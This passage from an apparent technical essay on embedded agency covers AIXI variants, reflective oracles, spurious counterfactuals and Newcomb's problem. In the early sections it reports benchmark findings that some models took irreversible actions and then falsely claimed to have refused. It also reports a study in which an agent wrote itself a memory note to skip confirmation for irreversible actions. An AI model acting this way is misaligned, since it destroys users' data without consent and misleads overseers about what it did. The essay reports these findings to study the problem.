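If we ignore constant factors, an agent that runs for a million steps would ask about 32,000 times if $n$ is 1 and about 530,000 times if $n$ is 10. Describing a computer screen would take far more than ten numbers.

The agent must also judge similarity correctly. The proof assumes that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. But a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by a single space from one that deletes everything on the disk. An agent that compared only the text would consider them almost identical. It would need to compare their effects, and those effects are much of what it was supposed to learn. The researchers acknowledge that their method needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar situations,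 and that nobody has one.

A language model trained on text about many dangers could ask less often than an agent that starts from nothing, but such models don't always stop when they should. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks to measure whether they held back when they should not act. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Some models took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Newer models may do better.

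*DelegationBench* (2026) distinguishes asking for missing information, such as which of two files the user means, from asking for permission, such as whether the agent may delete a file permanently. In one pair of scenarios, the agent would move a file to the trash in one and delete it permanently in the other. If a model is equally likely to go ahead in both cases, it isn't taking irreversibility into account.

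### Vases and disks

To compare the two diagnoses, we can sort mishaps by where they happen and whether anyone can undo them.

| | In the outside world | In the agent's own machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The agent misses a reward but can earn it next time | An error corrupts the agent's memory, and an engineer later repairs it |
| Irreversible | The agent breaks a vase | The agent wipes the disk that holds its policy and records |

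Standard reinforcement learning is built to handle a missed reward. A memory error violates its assumption that only learning changes the agent, but the harm may be temporary. Miles's agent, for example, recovered from the whisky because its table of values was still intact. Damage to the agent's machinery therefore does not by itself make learning impossible.

The vase and the disk share a different problem, which is that the agent cannot safely learn by trying. Testing whether the vase is fragile or the command is fatal risks the thing the agent wants to protect. Kosoy's pair of environments describes both cases equally well, and a mentor could prevent either loss by showing the agent beforehand what to do.

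The two cases differ in what happens after the first loss. Suppose a robot has to carry 100 identical vases, and the grip it prefers always breaks them. It breaks one, remembers what happened, and carries the other 99 safely. Now suppose an engineer runs a program on 100 computers, one after another, starting from the same backup each time. The program prefers a clean-up command that wipes the disk. It wipes the first disk and loses its record of doing so, and the next copy makes the same mistake. Unless someone outside notices, the program can wipe all 100 disks. The rival diagnosis explains why the first loss is hard to avoid, but the other 99 happen because each wipe also destroys the program's record of it.

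The two parts of the problem have different remedies. Backing up the disk makes the loss reversible, but the program learns nothing from it. That learning can happen in an outside training loop, which can't restore someone's files if the only copy is gone.

Damage to the agent's machinery can also change its rule for learning or deciding. The proofs about mentors assume that the agent keeps its record of the mentor's advice and its rule for when to ask. *The Memory Trap* (2026) describes how an ordinary conversation can change such a rule. A user asked an agent to delete a file the user had created that morning. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to just go ahead. The agent then saved a note that this user preferred action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", although the user had said nothing about irreversible actions.

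In a later task, a user asked the agent to remove an unreliable step from a storage setup. The step reapplied an access policy, so removing it could leave the storage less secure. Without the note, the agent asked for confirmation first and did nothing unsafe in ten runs. The note contains an instruction not to ask. Anyone who notices the note can delete it in a moment, so the change to the agent is reversible, but the agent may do something irreversible before anyone does.

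## What would a world model that contains the agent look like?

The agent that saved a note telling itself not to ask for confirmation changed how it would decide later. To predict the effect of such a note, an agent needs a world model in which its notes, code and hardware can change and its later actions depend on them. AIXI's hypotheses can describe the hardware, but they always treat AIXI's actions as inputs from outside the world. Researchers have proposed several replacements for these hypotheses, but each faces two obstacles.

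### Too small and too complex

One obstacle is that the agent is smaller than the world it has to model. Suppose a computer has 16 gigabytes of memory and the agent occupies 4 of them. A complete model of the computer would have to record all 16 gigabytes, including the 4 that contain the model. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* similarly argues that an agent can't hold a complete model of itself.

The agent can still know a lot about itself. A program can obtain a copy of its own source code, by a standard theorem of computability. The agent might even know the laws of physics and the exact starting state of the world, but it could work out only some of their consequences, and only roughly. Uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs is called logical uncertainty. Bayes' rule doesn't account for it, because the rule takes as given the probability of each observation under each hypothesis.

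The other obstacle remains even with unlimited computing power. No program can carry out AIXI's calculation, so a world that contains AIXI violates realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses.

Adding the missing world to the list doesn't solve this. Suppose Alice and Bob are agents that predict each other, and each has a list of policies the other might follow. Adding Alice's true policy to Bob's list changes his predictions and may change his best policy. His new policy may be missing from Alice's list, and adding it there may change her best policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes this circular dependence and concludes that the list must already contain the agents that reason with it. MIRI compares the problem to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to make it wrong.

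Without realizability, a Bayesian predictor's total loss is still guaranteed to exceed that of any hypothesis it considers by at most $\log(1/w)$, where $w$ is the hypothesis's prior weight. But its beliefs may never settle. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that the chance of heads is 1/4 or 3/4, and gives them equal prior weight. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 3/4 by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. When heads are five ahead, the predictor favours 3/4 by 243 to 1, and when tails are five ahead, it favours 1/4 just as strongly. Heads and tails keep overtaking each other, so the predictor never stops switching between the two hypotheses. Without realizability, an agent may also misjudge what causes what. According to MIRI, the existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume realizability.

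### Bridge hypotheses

Naturalized induction, Bensinger's term for how a physical process should form beliefs about the world it belongs to, raises a further difficulty. A physical description of a computer refers to voltages and memory cells, while the agent's evidence consists of screens and rewards. MIRI quotes the researcher Caspar Oesterheld, who calls this a type mismatch between "mental stuff" and "physics stuff". AIXI avoids the mismatch because each of its hypotheses takes the agent's actions as input and produces its percepts as output. A purely physical hypothesis has no such inputs and outputs, so it doesn't predict what the agent will see unless something also specifies where in the world the agent is.

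A bridge hypothesis links an agent's model of the world to its observations. For a program that operates the computer it runs on, one bridge hypothesis might be "my next observation is whatever is stored at address 5,000". Another might be "my next observation is whatever the process running my code reads from the screen". Both rules make the same predictions until the operating system moves the program to another part of memory. The address rule then predicts that the program will observe garbage, and a single move can refute it because the program doesn't. But if the address rule takes 40 bits to state and the process rule takes 50, a prior like AIXI's initially gives the address rule about 1,000 times as much weight.

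These bridges also give different predictions about a kernel panic. The process rule implies that observations will stop because the process no longer runs, while the address rule implies that the agent will go on observing whatever is left in memory. The agent can't learn which rule is right from anything it sees after the panic, but it can learn this beforehand from harmless moves between addresses. This suggests a partial answer to the anvil argument. An agent can learn from ordinary events which physical process its observations depend on, and then predict what would destroy that process.

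Bridges have their own problems. If two copies of the agent's program run on one machine, a complete physical description still doesn't specify which copy the agent is. MIRI also doubts that self-knowledge, a theory of the universe and a bridge between them are the right parts to start with, and remarks that babies don't seem to learn this way. Most proposals with developed mathematics avoid bridges by directly predicting the agent's stream of actions and observations.

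### Joint AIXI

The simplest such proposal changes what AIXI predicts. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter study "joint AIXI", which predicts the whole history as one sequence:

$$\xi_U(a_1e_1 \dots a_te_t) = \sum_i w_i\, \nu_i(a_1e_1 \dots a_te_t)$$

Each $\nu_i$ is a semimeasure that gives probabilities for actions $a$ as well as percepts $e$, and $w_i$ is its prior weight. To plan, the agent needs the probability of a percept after an action, which it gets by conditioning:

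$$\xi(e_t \mid h a_t) = \frac{\xi_U(h a_t e_t)}{\xi_U(h a_t)}$$

Joint AIXI can therefore learn from its own actions, whereas ordinary AIXI would learn nothing from an action alone. Suppose joint AIXI considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, its processor is overheating and it issues "delete" 80% of the time. Under the second, its processor is healthy and it issues "delete" 10% of the time. If it finds that it has issued "delete", an overheating processor becomes eight times as likely as a healthy one.

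But joint AIXI still chooses its actions by a calculation that none of its hypotheses can perform. The process that generates its history is therefore outside its hypothesis class, and the usual proofs that it learns don't apply. Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

They test it in about the simplest environment possible. There are two actions, 0 and 1, and the environment copies each action back as the reward. A person would notice the pattern within a few steps. Yet for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward never settles at 1. It keeps dropping below some fixed level, and as a result

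$$\prod_{k=1}^{t} \xi(e_k = a_k \mid h_{<k} a_k) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $h_{<k}$ is the history before step $k$. If the probability drops to 0.9 at a hundred steps, for example, those steps alone reduce the product to about 0.00003. For ordinary AIXI, the product can't fall below the prior weight of the program that copies actions. If that program is 10 bits long, the limit is about 1/1,000, so AIXI can make only a limited amount of error in total.

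No program can generate the sequences that defeat joint AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose one itself, so the theorem doesn't show that it would fail in practice.

Normalising the probabilities fixes this problem. Joint AIXI's predictions then converge to the correct percepts in any deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, as long as the interaction never ends. Wyeth and Hutter think this result is unlikely to extend to random environments, but the question is open.

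Because normalisation fixes the failure, we can work out where the lost probability went. Suppose that, late in the sequence, joint AIXI gives the correct reward a probability of 0.9. If the wrong reward had the other 0.1, normalisation would change nothing. Since normalisation brings the figure close to 1, almost all of the 0.1 must belong to hypotheses in which the history ends. Joint AIXI keeps assigning probability to an ending that never happens. Normalisation removes that probability, but it would also do so if the history really were about to end.

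### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI falls outside its own hypotheses because it is harder to compute than they are. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to make an agent no harder to compute than its hypotheses. They used an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as whether a given program will ever halt. Programs that consult an oracle usually raise new questions that only a stronger oracle can answer. The researchers' reflective oracle, however, answers questions about programs that consult it.

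Each question has the form "does program $M$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?" The oracle returns yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may return yes or no at random.

The random answers prevent paradoxes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of a program that queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, which makes the answer false. Always answering no is also false, because the program then always outputs 1. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random in that case.

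The same oracle lets agents predict each other. Suppose two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins if the sides match, and the dodger wins if they differ. If each tried to simulate the other, neither simulation would finish. Instead, each asks the oracle whether the other will show heads with probability greater than 1/2. If the answer is yes, the matcher shows heads and the dodger shows tails. If the answer is no, the matcher shows tails and the dodger shows heads.

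Suppose the matcher's probability of heads were above 1/2. The dodger would then always show tails, so the matcher would too, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. The only consistent answer is that both show heads half the time, which is also the game-theoretic solution.

Reflective oracles exist, and an ordinary computation can approximate one by giving answers that eventually settle, although nobody can tell when they have settled. If AIXI's hypotheses are programs with access to such an oracle, the agent can run on the same kind of machine as its hypotheses, so it can learn about worlds that contain other agents like itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter call this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because the agent could give provisional answers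 at any time. They consider it seriously limited because it still assumes unlimited computation, which makes it unclear what the approach implies about an agent that improves itself.

### Doubting one's own policy

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, has to predict its own future actions, whereas AIXI assumes that its future actions will be the best ones. Self-AIXI has one set of beliefs about its environment, which it updates on percepts, and another about its own policy, which it updates on actions. At each step it takes the action with the highest expected return, assuming it will then act as its policy beliefs predict. Because it always chooses this way, it can learn to expect that it will keep choosing well.

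Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's behaviour approaches AIXI's under certain assumptions. One is that Self-AIXI's true policy is among those it considers. They gave no example in which this holds, but reflective oracles provide one. Another assumption concerns what the agent expects after actions it doesn't take. Wyeth (2025) objects in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that this comes close to assuming the conclusion.

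He illustrates the problem with an agent on an island. It wants to reach a second island and is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose reaching the second island is worth 10 points, staying put is worth 5 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks there is a 40% chance that it will choose to swim, jumping in has an expected value of 4, so it stays and never finds out that it would have swum, whereas AIXI would jump in.

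*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such failures are possible even with a Solomonoff prior, which gives simpler hypotheses more weight. For any agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on its self-prediction after that, there is a computable environment and a choice of universal computer for which the agent never learns to act optimally by its own beliefs, even though realizability holds.

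However, it is sometimes useful for an agent to doubt that it will act as it plans. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because it would assume each time that it will follow its plan. Wyeth's proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines a reflective oracle with joint prediction of actions and percepts, and looks one step ahead as Self-AIXI does. It can learn that it misbehaves in those rooms and avoid them.

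Wyeth gives conditions under which this agent's estimates of each action's value become correct. A program with access to the oracle must be able to describe the environment, the agent's policy and the corruption of its actions. The corruption must also give every action a fixed minimum chance of occurring, so that the agent sees what each one does. He tried to prove that an agent that trusts itself enough acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken. An agent's estimates for actions it doesn't take can be too low, as they are on the island.

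With a reflective oracle, it matters little whether an agent starts with separate beliefs about itself and its environment or with joint ones. Wyeth shows that the two resulting probability distributions differ by at most a constant factor, so an agent that starts by assuming it is separate from the world can approximately learn that it isn't.

### From environments to universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, most of them at Google, replace environments with "universes". A universe $\lambda$ gives the probability of each action after a history, $\lambda(a \mid h)$, and of each percept after that action, $\lambda(e \mid h a)$. The agent's beliefs are a weighted mixture:

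$$\rho(h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda)\, \lambda(h)$$

The agent updates the weights after each of its actions as well as each percept. So far this resembles joint AIXI, but the set of universes is built to contain the agent.

Their central theorem concerns the true universe $\upsilon$, which combines the agent with everything around it. If $\upsilon$ has positive weight in the mixture, then with probability 1

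$$D_\infty(\rho, \upsilon \mid h_{1:t}) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

where $h_{1:t}$ is the history up to step $t$ and $D_\infty$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $\rho$ and $\upsilon$ give to any future event. The agent comes to predict its own actions, the actions of other agents, and the effects of their predictions about it. The theorem doesn't require the world to stay the same, so the other agents may be learning too.

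The condition is hard to satisfy because the true universe depends on the agent's policy, which depends on $\rho$. The researchers satisfy it using a new oracle that answers questions such as "does $\rho$ give the next bit a probability greater than $p$?" The mixture $\rho$ is itself an average over programs that consult this oracle. They prove that a consistent such oracle exists and call the predictor a reflective universal inductor.

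The proof requires each program to fix, before each bit of output, how many questions it may ask. Exact planning can need infinitely many questions, so the agents plan approximately, looking further ahead and more precisely over time. Another version, built on the older reflective oracles, allows unlimited planning.

What distinguishes these agents from dualistic ones is that their beliefs about themselves can carry information about the world. For a universe made up of a policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$, the researchers measure this by

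$$S = \log \frac{w(\lambda)}{w(\pi)\,w(\nu)}$$

If $S$ is zero for every universe, the agent behaves exactly like a dualistic Bayesian agent. $S$ is positive if, for example, the environment contains another program that shares the agent's code. A prior that favours short descriptions gives such universes more weight, because two copies of a 1,000-bit agent take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated agents of that size take about 2,000. The researchers prove that every Solomonoff prior links agent and environment in this way, and that $S$ has no upper limit.

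### Meeting a similar agent

For example, suppose two programs run on the same processor. In each round, they simultaneously choose whether to share it or grab it. If both share, each gets 2 points, and if both grab, each gets 1. If only one grabs, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each program gains a point by grabbing whatever the other does, yet both do better if both share than if both grab.

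Meulemans and colleagues work through a version with two identical agents that don't know they are identical. Each cares only about the present round. Each starts with a probability $\alpha$ that the other is an exact copy, and otherwise treats the other as an independent draw from a range of policies. Let $m_k$ be the chance that a policy from this range would grab for the first $k$ rounds against an opponent that also grabs. After $k$ rounds of mutual grabbing, each agent's probability that it faces a copy is

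$$q = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Sharing earns 1 point more than grabbing if the other agent is a copy, because the copy will do the same, and 1 point less if the other agent is independent. If the agent assigns probability $q$ to the other being a copy, its expected gain from sharing is $q - (1-q)$, so it shares when $q$ exceeds 1/2.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $m_k = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 2^{-k}$, so that 5% of independent policies always grab. Before the first round, $q$ is 10%. Over four rounds of mutual grabbing, it rises to 17%, 28%, 40% and just over 50%, and both agents share from the fifth round on. If $\alpha$ is only 0.04, $q$ never rises above about 45%, so both agents grab forever.

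Both outcomes are examples of a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent acts optimally by its own beliefs and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. The researchers prove that their agents come arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium in any repeated game where the conditions of the convergence theorem hold and every agent sees the others' actions. This result doesn't guarantee cooperation, which depends here on the prior. The calculation also treats an agent's choice as evidence about the other's choice, and decision theorists disagree about whether it should.

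Linking an agent's beliefs about itself to its beliefs about the world can also do harm. An agent with a dogmatic prior, like those Leike and Hutter constructed, may believe that any departure from its routine will cause disaster. An embedded agent can instead treat the departure as evidence that it already lives in a bad universe. The researchers prove that suitable beliefs of this kind can make any deterministic policy look best.

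The theory also requires all agents to consult the same oracle, so their predictions about one another are consistent from the start. Real agents would have to reach that consistency by themselves. Meulemans and colleagues compare their predictor to today's large models, which also predict both actions and observations, but they expect any practical approximation to violate the realizability condition.

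### Which computations is the world running?

Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism, from 2021, addresses the same problem as bridge hypotheses. The agent is "infra-Bayesian" because it considers a range of probability distributions instead of committing to one, and plans for the worst case among them. Its hypotheses describe a world with no special place for the agent, hence "physicalism".

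Each hypothesis relates the state of the physical world to the outputs of computer programs, one of which is the agent. The agent doesn't know all of these outputs in advance, not even its own. A construction called the bridge transform then determines which programs the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a program if a different output from that program would have required different physical facts.

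For example, suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and a screen displays a digit. If a hypothesis allows only the combinations "output 0, screen 0" and "output 1, screen 1", the screen depends on the program, so the world runs the program. If the hypothesis instead allows only "output 0, screen 1" and "output 1, screen 1", nothing physical depends on the program, and the hypothesis gives no reason to think the world runs it.

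The agent therefore needs no memory address or other pointer to find itself. It is present wherever physical facts depend on its program's output, and there may be several such places. Its goals concern which computations the world runs and what they output, rather than its own stream of rewards.

The bridge transform can establish that the world runs a computation, but it can't rule one out. An agent that plans for the worst case would have to assume the world already runs any computation the agent wants to prevent. Kosoy's original theory therefore allows only goals for which running an extra computation never makes things worse.

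Wyeth considers the wider infra-Bayesian programme more promising than attempts to put probabilities on the results of unfinished computations. He adds that because its researchers invent algorithms with provably good properties, it may be hard to show that the theory describes a superintelligent system, which could have invented better algorithms. The 2026 experiment with infra-Bayesian learners tested how they handle risky environments, not whether they can locate themselves in a physical world.

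### Can these models represent a crash?

A program about to run a fatal command needs a model that can express "this action stops my computation". The program also has to reach that conclusion with the processor and time it has.

| Proposal | "This action stops my computation" | Limited computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge hypotheses | Yes, if the bridge picks out the right physical process | Not addressed |
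| Joint AIXI | As missing probability, unless the designer normalises | No |
| Reflective oracles, including self-reflective AIXI | Only as a special percept, such as a permanent black screen | No |
| Self-AIXI | Depends on the environments it considers | No |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | As missing probability with the new oracle, but not with the older one | Planning is approximate, but the oracle is uncomputable |
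| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Yes, as a world that no longer depends on the agent's later outputs | Represents unknown program outputs, but sets no limit on computing |

Reflective oracles have trouble representing the absence of output because they must assign a probability to every output, even for a program that never produces one. If a hypothesis predicts that nothing will follow a command, the oracle arbitrarily divides the missing probability between the outputs 0 and 1, so the agent still expects a percept. The new oracle of Meulemans and colleagues leaves that probability missing, and they suggest assigning it to a special symbol meaning that the universe, including the agent, has ceased to exist. A kernel panic would also end the agent's history, though not the universe.

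The older oracles can still handle death if some hypothesis predicts a permanent black screen with a reward of 0, which Martin and colleagues showed is equivalent to death for planning. But like AIXI, none of these agents is guaranteed to consider a fatal command dangerous before it first uses one.

The benefit is clearer for damage that leaves the agent running. Self-AIXI, self-reflective AIXI and the Google group's planners with a limited horizon can all predict that they will choose badly later, as the robot does in the radioactive rooms. AIXI's planning formula rules out such a prediction. An agent that predicts its own behaviour could also learn that a note telling it not to ask for confirmation will make it act more rashly.

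The problem of limited computing power remains largely unsolved. Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded agents have limited computing power, but MIRI objects that their definition takes the viewpoint of a designer outside the world, whereas an embedded agent needs principles it could use itself. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can address the problem directly. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so a theory of such agents can't explain when to use one.

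Treating mathematical facts like any other uncertain facts doesn't work well either. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities can agree with everything that follows from a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If an agent starts with computable probabilities and updates them on each new proof, none of its hypotheses is correct, and its beliefs can swing back and forth like those of the coin predictor. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed, requires only that the agent's beliefs avoid sure losses against bets that someone could work out quickly. MIRI describes logical induction as an early attempt.

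This gap matters for the program at the computer, which could have the kernel's entire source code on its disk, including the code that would make a certain command cause a panic. An agent like AIXI would deduce this immediately, but a real program would have to decide how many of the kernel's millions of lines to check before running the command, and what to believe about the rest.

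## How should an agent choose when its choice is part of what it predicts?

A program with a perfect model of its computer, including itself, would still have to choose a command. Like Emmy, it can't just feed in one action after another and compare the results. Its model contains the calculation that leads to the choice, so the model predicts one action and rules out the rest. If the program asks what would happen if it ran a different command, it is asking about something its model predicts won't happen.

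Ordinary probability leaves that question without an answer. The probability of outcome $B$ given action $A$ is

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{P(B \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}$$

and if the agent is certain that it won't take action $A$, this is 0/0. An agent that reasons by logical proof can do even worse, because it may reach a definite answer that leads it to the wrong choice.

### The five-and-ten problem

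Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent that can take either five dollars or ten and cares only about money. Two short programs describe the agent, $A$, and the world, $U$. Each program can refer to the other's code.

```
A:  look for a proof of "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y"
    if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, output 5
    otherwise, output 10

U:  if A = 10, output 10
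    if A = 5, output 5
```

An agent can take either five or ten dollars, and it receives the amount it takes. It searches for a proof that taking five pays $x$ and taking ten pays $y$, where $x > y$ and each can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes five if it finds such a proof and ten otherwise. If it searches for long enough, it finds one and takes the five dollars, even though no such proof should exist.

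The proof is of the sentence $P$: "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof.
2. A long enough search will find it. In $P$, $x$ is 5 and $y$ is 0, so the agent outputs 5.
3. The world then outputs 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't output 10. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then", so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
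5. Therefore, if $P$ has a proof, $P$ is true. The agent's proof system can verify this argument, because it has the code of both programs.
6. Löb's theorem, from 1955, states that if a system can prove "if $P$ has a proof, then $P$ is true", it can also prove $P$.
7. So $P$ does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes five dollars.

By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true" only for sentences that it can prove anyway. An essay in Inference explains why this is surprising. If the system's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so one might expect it to be able to prove the implication for every sentence.

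The agent takes five because it has proved that taking ten would bring nothing, which is true only because it takes five. Its reasoning contains no logical error, and more thinking doesn't correct the belief. Demski and Garrabrant call this belief a spurious counterfactual.

In the discussion under *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), an online version of this material, a reader objected that people take the ten dollars without difficulty. Demski replied that someone who knows they will take the ten may also believe something absurd about taking the five, such as that they would have to be blind to do it. This belief is harmless because they still take the ten. A formal agent, however, can hold such a belief about the better option and be unable to correct it.

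### What the fixes cost

One fix is to look for short proofs first. In this simple world, the proof that taking the ten yields ten is very short, so an agent that acts on the first informative proof it finds will take the ten. But a genuine proof has to work through what the world does, so it gets longer in a more complicated world. A spurious proof can skip that work and hardly gets longer, so the agent may find it first.

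Another fix is the "chicken rule": if the agent ever proves that it will take a certain action, it takes a different one. A consistent proof system then can't prove what the agent will do, which blocks the circular argument. Garrabrant pointed out that the rule can fail if the proof search misses some provable statements. The agent might prove "I take 5 and 1 + 1 = 2" without ever listing "I take 5" separately, so the rule would not apply.

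A third approach relies on the fact that no agent can be certain its hardware will work. Every action then has some small probability, which avoids 0/0. But the agent may predict the effects of a hardware fault instead of those of the action. Suppose a program always restarts a frozen service with one command, and would use a second, better command only if radiation had damaged its memory. A program with damaged memory would probably cause other harm too. The program therefore expects disaster to follow the second command, so it never uses that command.

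The problem also affects agents that learn from experience. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* considers an agent whose beliefs work like prices in a betting market. If the agent takes five, the market cancels all bets on what would have followed from taking ten. A wealthy trader can keep betting that ten pays nothing, which leads the agent to take five, so the trader never loses money and the price stays wrong forever. A dogmatic prior persists in the same way, because it leads the agent to avoid the action that would refute it.

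The agent can avoid this by exploring, taking each action with a small probability $\varepsilon$. It then learns that choosing the ten yields ten, and chooses it nearly all the time. However, a program that tries every command will eventually try the fatal one. The agent must also be unable to predict when it will explore. Otherwise, it could treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

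Even unpredictable exploration can mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. A random theft might pay well, because the interviewer couldn't foresee it or might excuse it as a one-off. But the interviewer wouldn't hire an agent with a policy of stealing. An agent that learned only from exploration would wrongly conclude that such a policy pays well.

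### Newcomb's problem

The interviewer responds to a prediction of what the agent will do. The best-known problem of this kind is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box, and can take either the closed box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. If the agent is a program, the predictor could have made its prediction by running a copy of it.

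Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe such problems with a hidden state $s$, here the contents of the closed box. An agent that follows evidential decision theory treats its own action $a$ as evidence about $s$. It gives outcome $e$ the probability

$$P(e \mid a) = \sum_s P(e \mid s, a)\, P(s \mid a)$$

An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its action can cause. It replaces $P(s \mid a)$ with $P(s)$, because its choice can't affect what is already in the box. Suppose the predictor is wrong 1% of the time and the agent initially thinks the closed box is equally likely to be full or empty.

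| Expected payment | Closed box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Causal | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational. Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box, whatever the closed box contains, but agents that take one box usually end up much richer.

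Evidential reasoning can also lead an agent to a worse outcome. In another of Everitt and colleagues' examples, half the population has a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Being infected subtracts 10 points, and petting a kitten adds 1. Infected people pet a kitten 80% of the time and healthy people 20% of the time. An evidential agent expects −7 points if it pets the kitten and −2 if it doesn't, so it refuses, even though refusing has no effect on whether it is infected. A causal agent expects −4 if it pets the kitten and −5 if it doesn't, so it pets the kitten and gains a point. Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by how much utility its followers get, and conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

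Their causal graphs also leave out the link between two copies of a program. If an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own source code, the two choices must match, but neither causes the other. Functional decision theory addresses this by having the agent choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses extended causal graphs to compare functional decision theory with the other two theories.

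### Sequences of actions

When an agent acts repeatedly, it can treat its next action as evidence, or its whole plan. Everitt and colleagues define the value of a policy $\pi$ recursively. After history $h$ and action $a_t$, it is the sum over possible percepts $e_t$ of each percept's probability multiplied by its utility plus the value of what follows. The three versions of the theory use different probabilities for the next percept:

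| Version | Probability of the next percept | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | $\mu(e_t \mid h, a_t)$ | $\mu(s \mid h, a_t)$ |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(e_t \mid h, a_t, \pi_{t+1:m})$ | $\mu(s \mid h, a_t, \pi_{t+1:m})$ |
| Causal | $\mu(e_t \mid h, \text{do}(a_t))$ | $\mu(s \mid h)$ |

Here $\mu$ is the agent's model, $m$ is the last step, and $\pi_{t+1:m}$ is the rest of the plan. The expression $\text{do}(a_t)$ means that something outside the model sets the action, so the action provides no evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal agents need only one version, because their planned actions provide no evidence either.

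All three agents learn from actions they have already taken. In the earlier example, an overheating and a healthy processor start out equally likely, and issuing "delete" makes overheating eight times as likely as a healthy processor. While considering "delete", an action-evidential agent already puts the probability of overheating at 89% if it issues the command. A causal agent uses 50% while it decides, then moves to 89% once the command is in its history. Ahmed argues in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective* that this change of view is a flaw. When choosing, a causal agent ignores evidence that it will use later, so one can construct a series of choices in which it is certain to lose.

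Evidential agents have their own difficulty with later evidence. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look inside the closed box before choosing, and considers the plan "look, then take only the closed box". An action-evidential agent values this plan at $500,000, because looking is not evidence about what the box contains. A policy-evidential agent values it at $990,000, because planning to take one box is evidence that the box is full. But neither agent would follow the plan. After seeing the million, it would learn nothing more about the box from its own choice, so it would take both boxes for $1,001,000. Everitt and colleagues allow only plans that the agent will still want to follow later, so both evidential agents refuse to look, even when looking is free.

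A causal agent may pay to commit itself to taking one box. Suppose that, before the prediction, it can pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. It signs, takes one box and expects $700,000, compared with $501,000 without the contract. An evidential agent doesn't sign, because it expects $990,000 without the contract.

The causal agent's choices also depend on how the designer describes the problem. A designer can treat the uncertainty as chance instead of a hidden state without changing any of the probabilities of actions and percepts. The evidential agents' choices stay the same, but the causal agent then chooses as the action-evidential agent does. Everitt and colleagues know of no general rule for deciding which description is right.

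### What an ordinary learner does

A reinforcement learner doesn't need to adopt either theory, because it can try both options and compare the results. If the predictor guesses each individual action, including exploratory ones, with fixed accuracy, Newcomb's problem is an ordinary Markov decision process. The learner finds that taking one box pays about $990,000 on average and taking both pays about $11,000, so it takes one.

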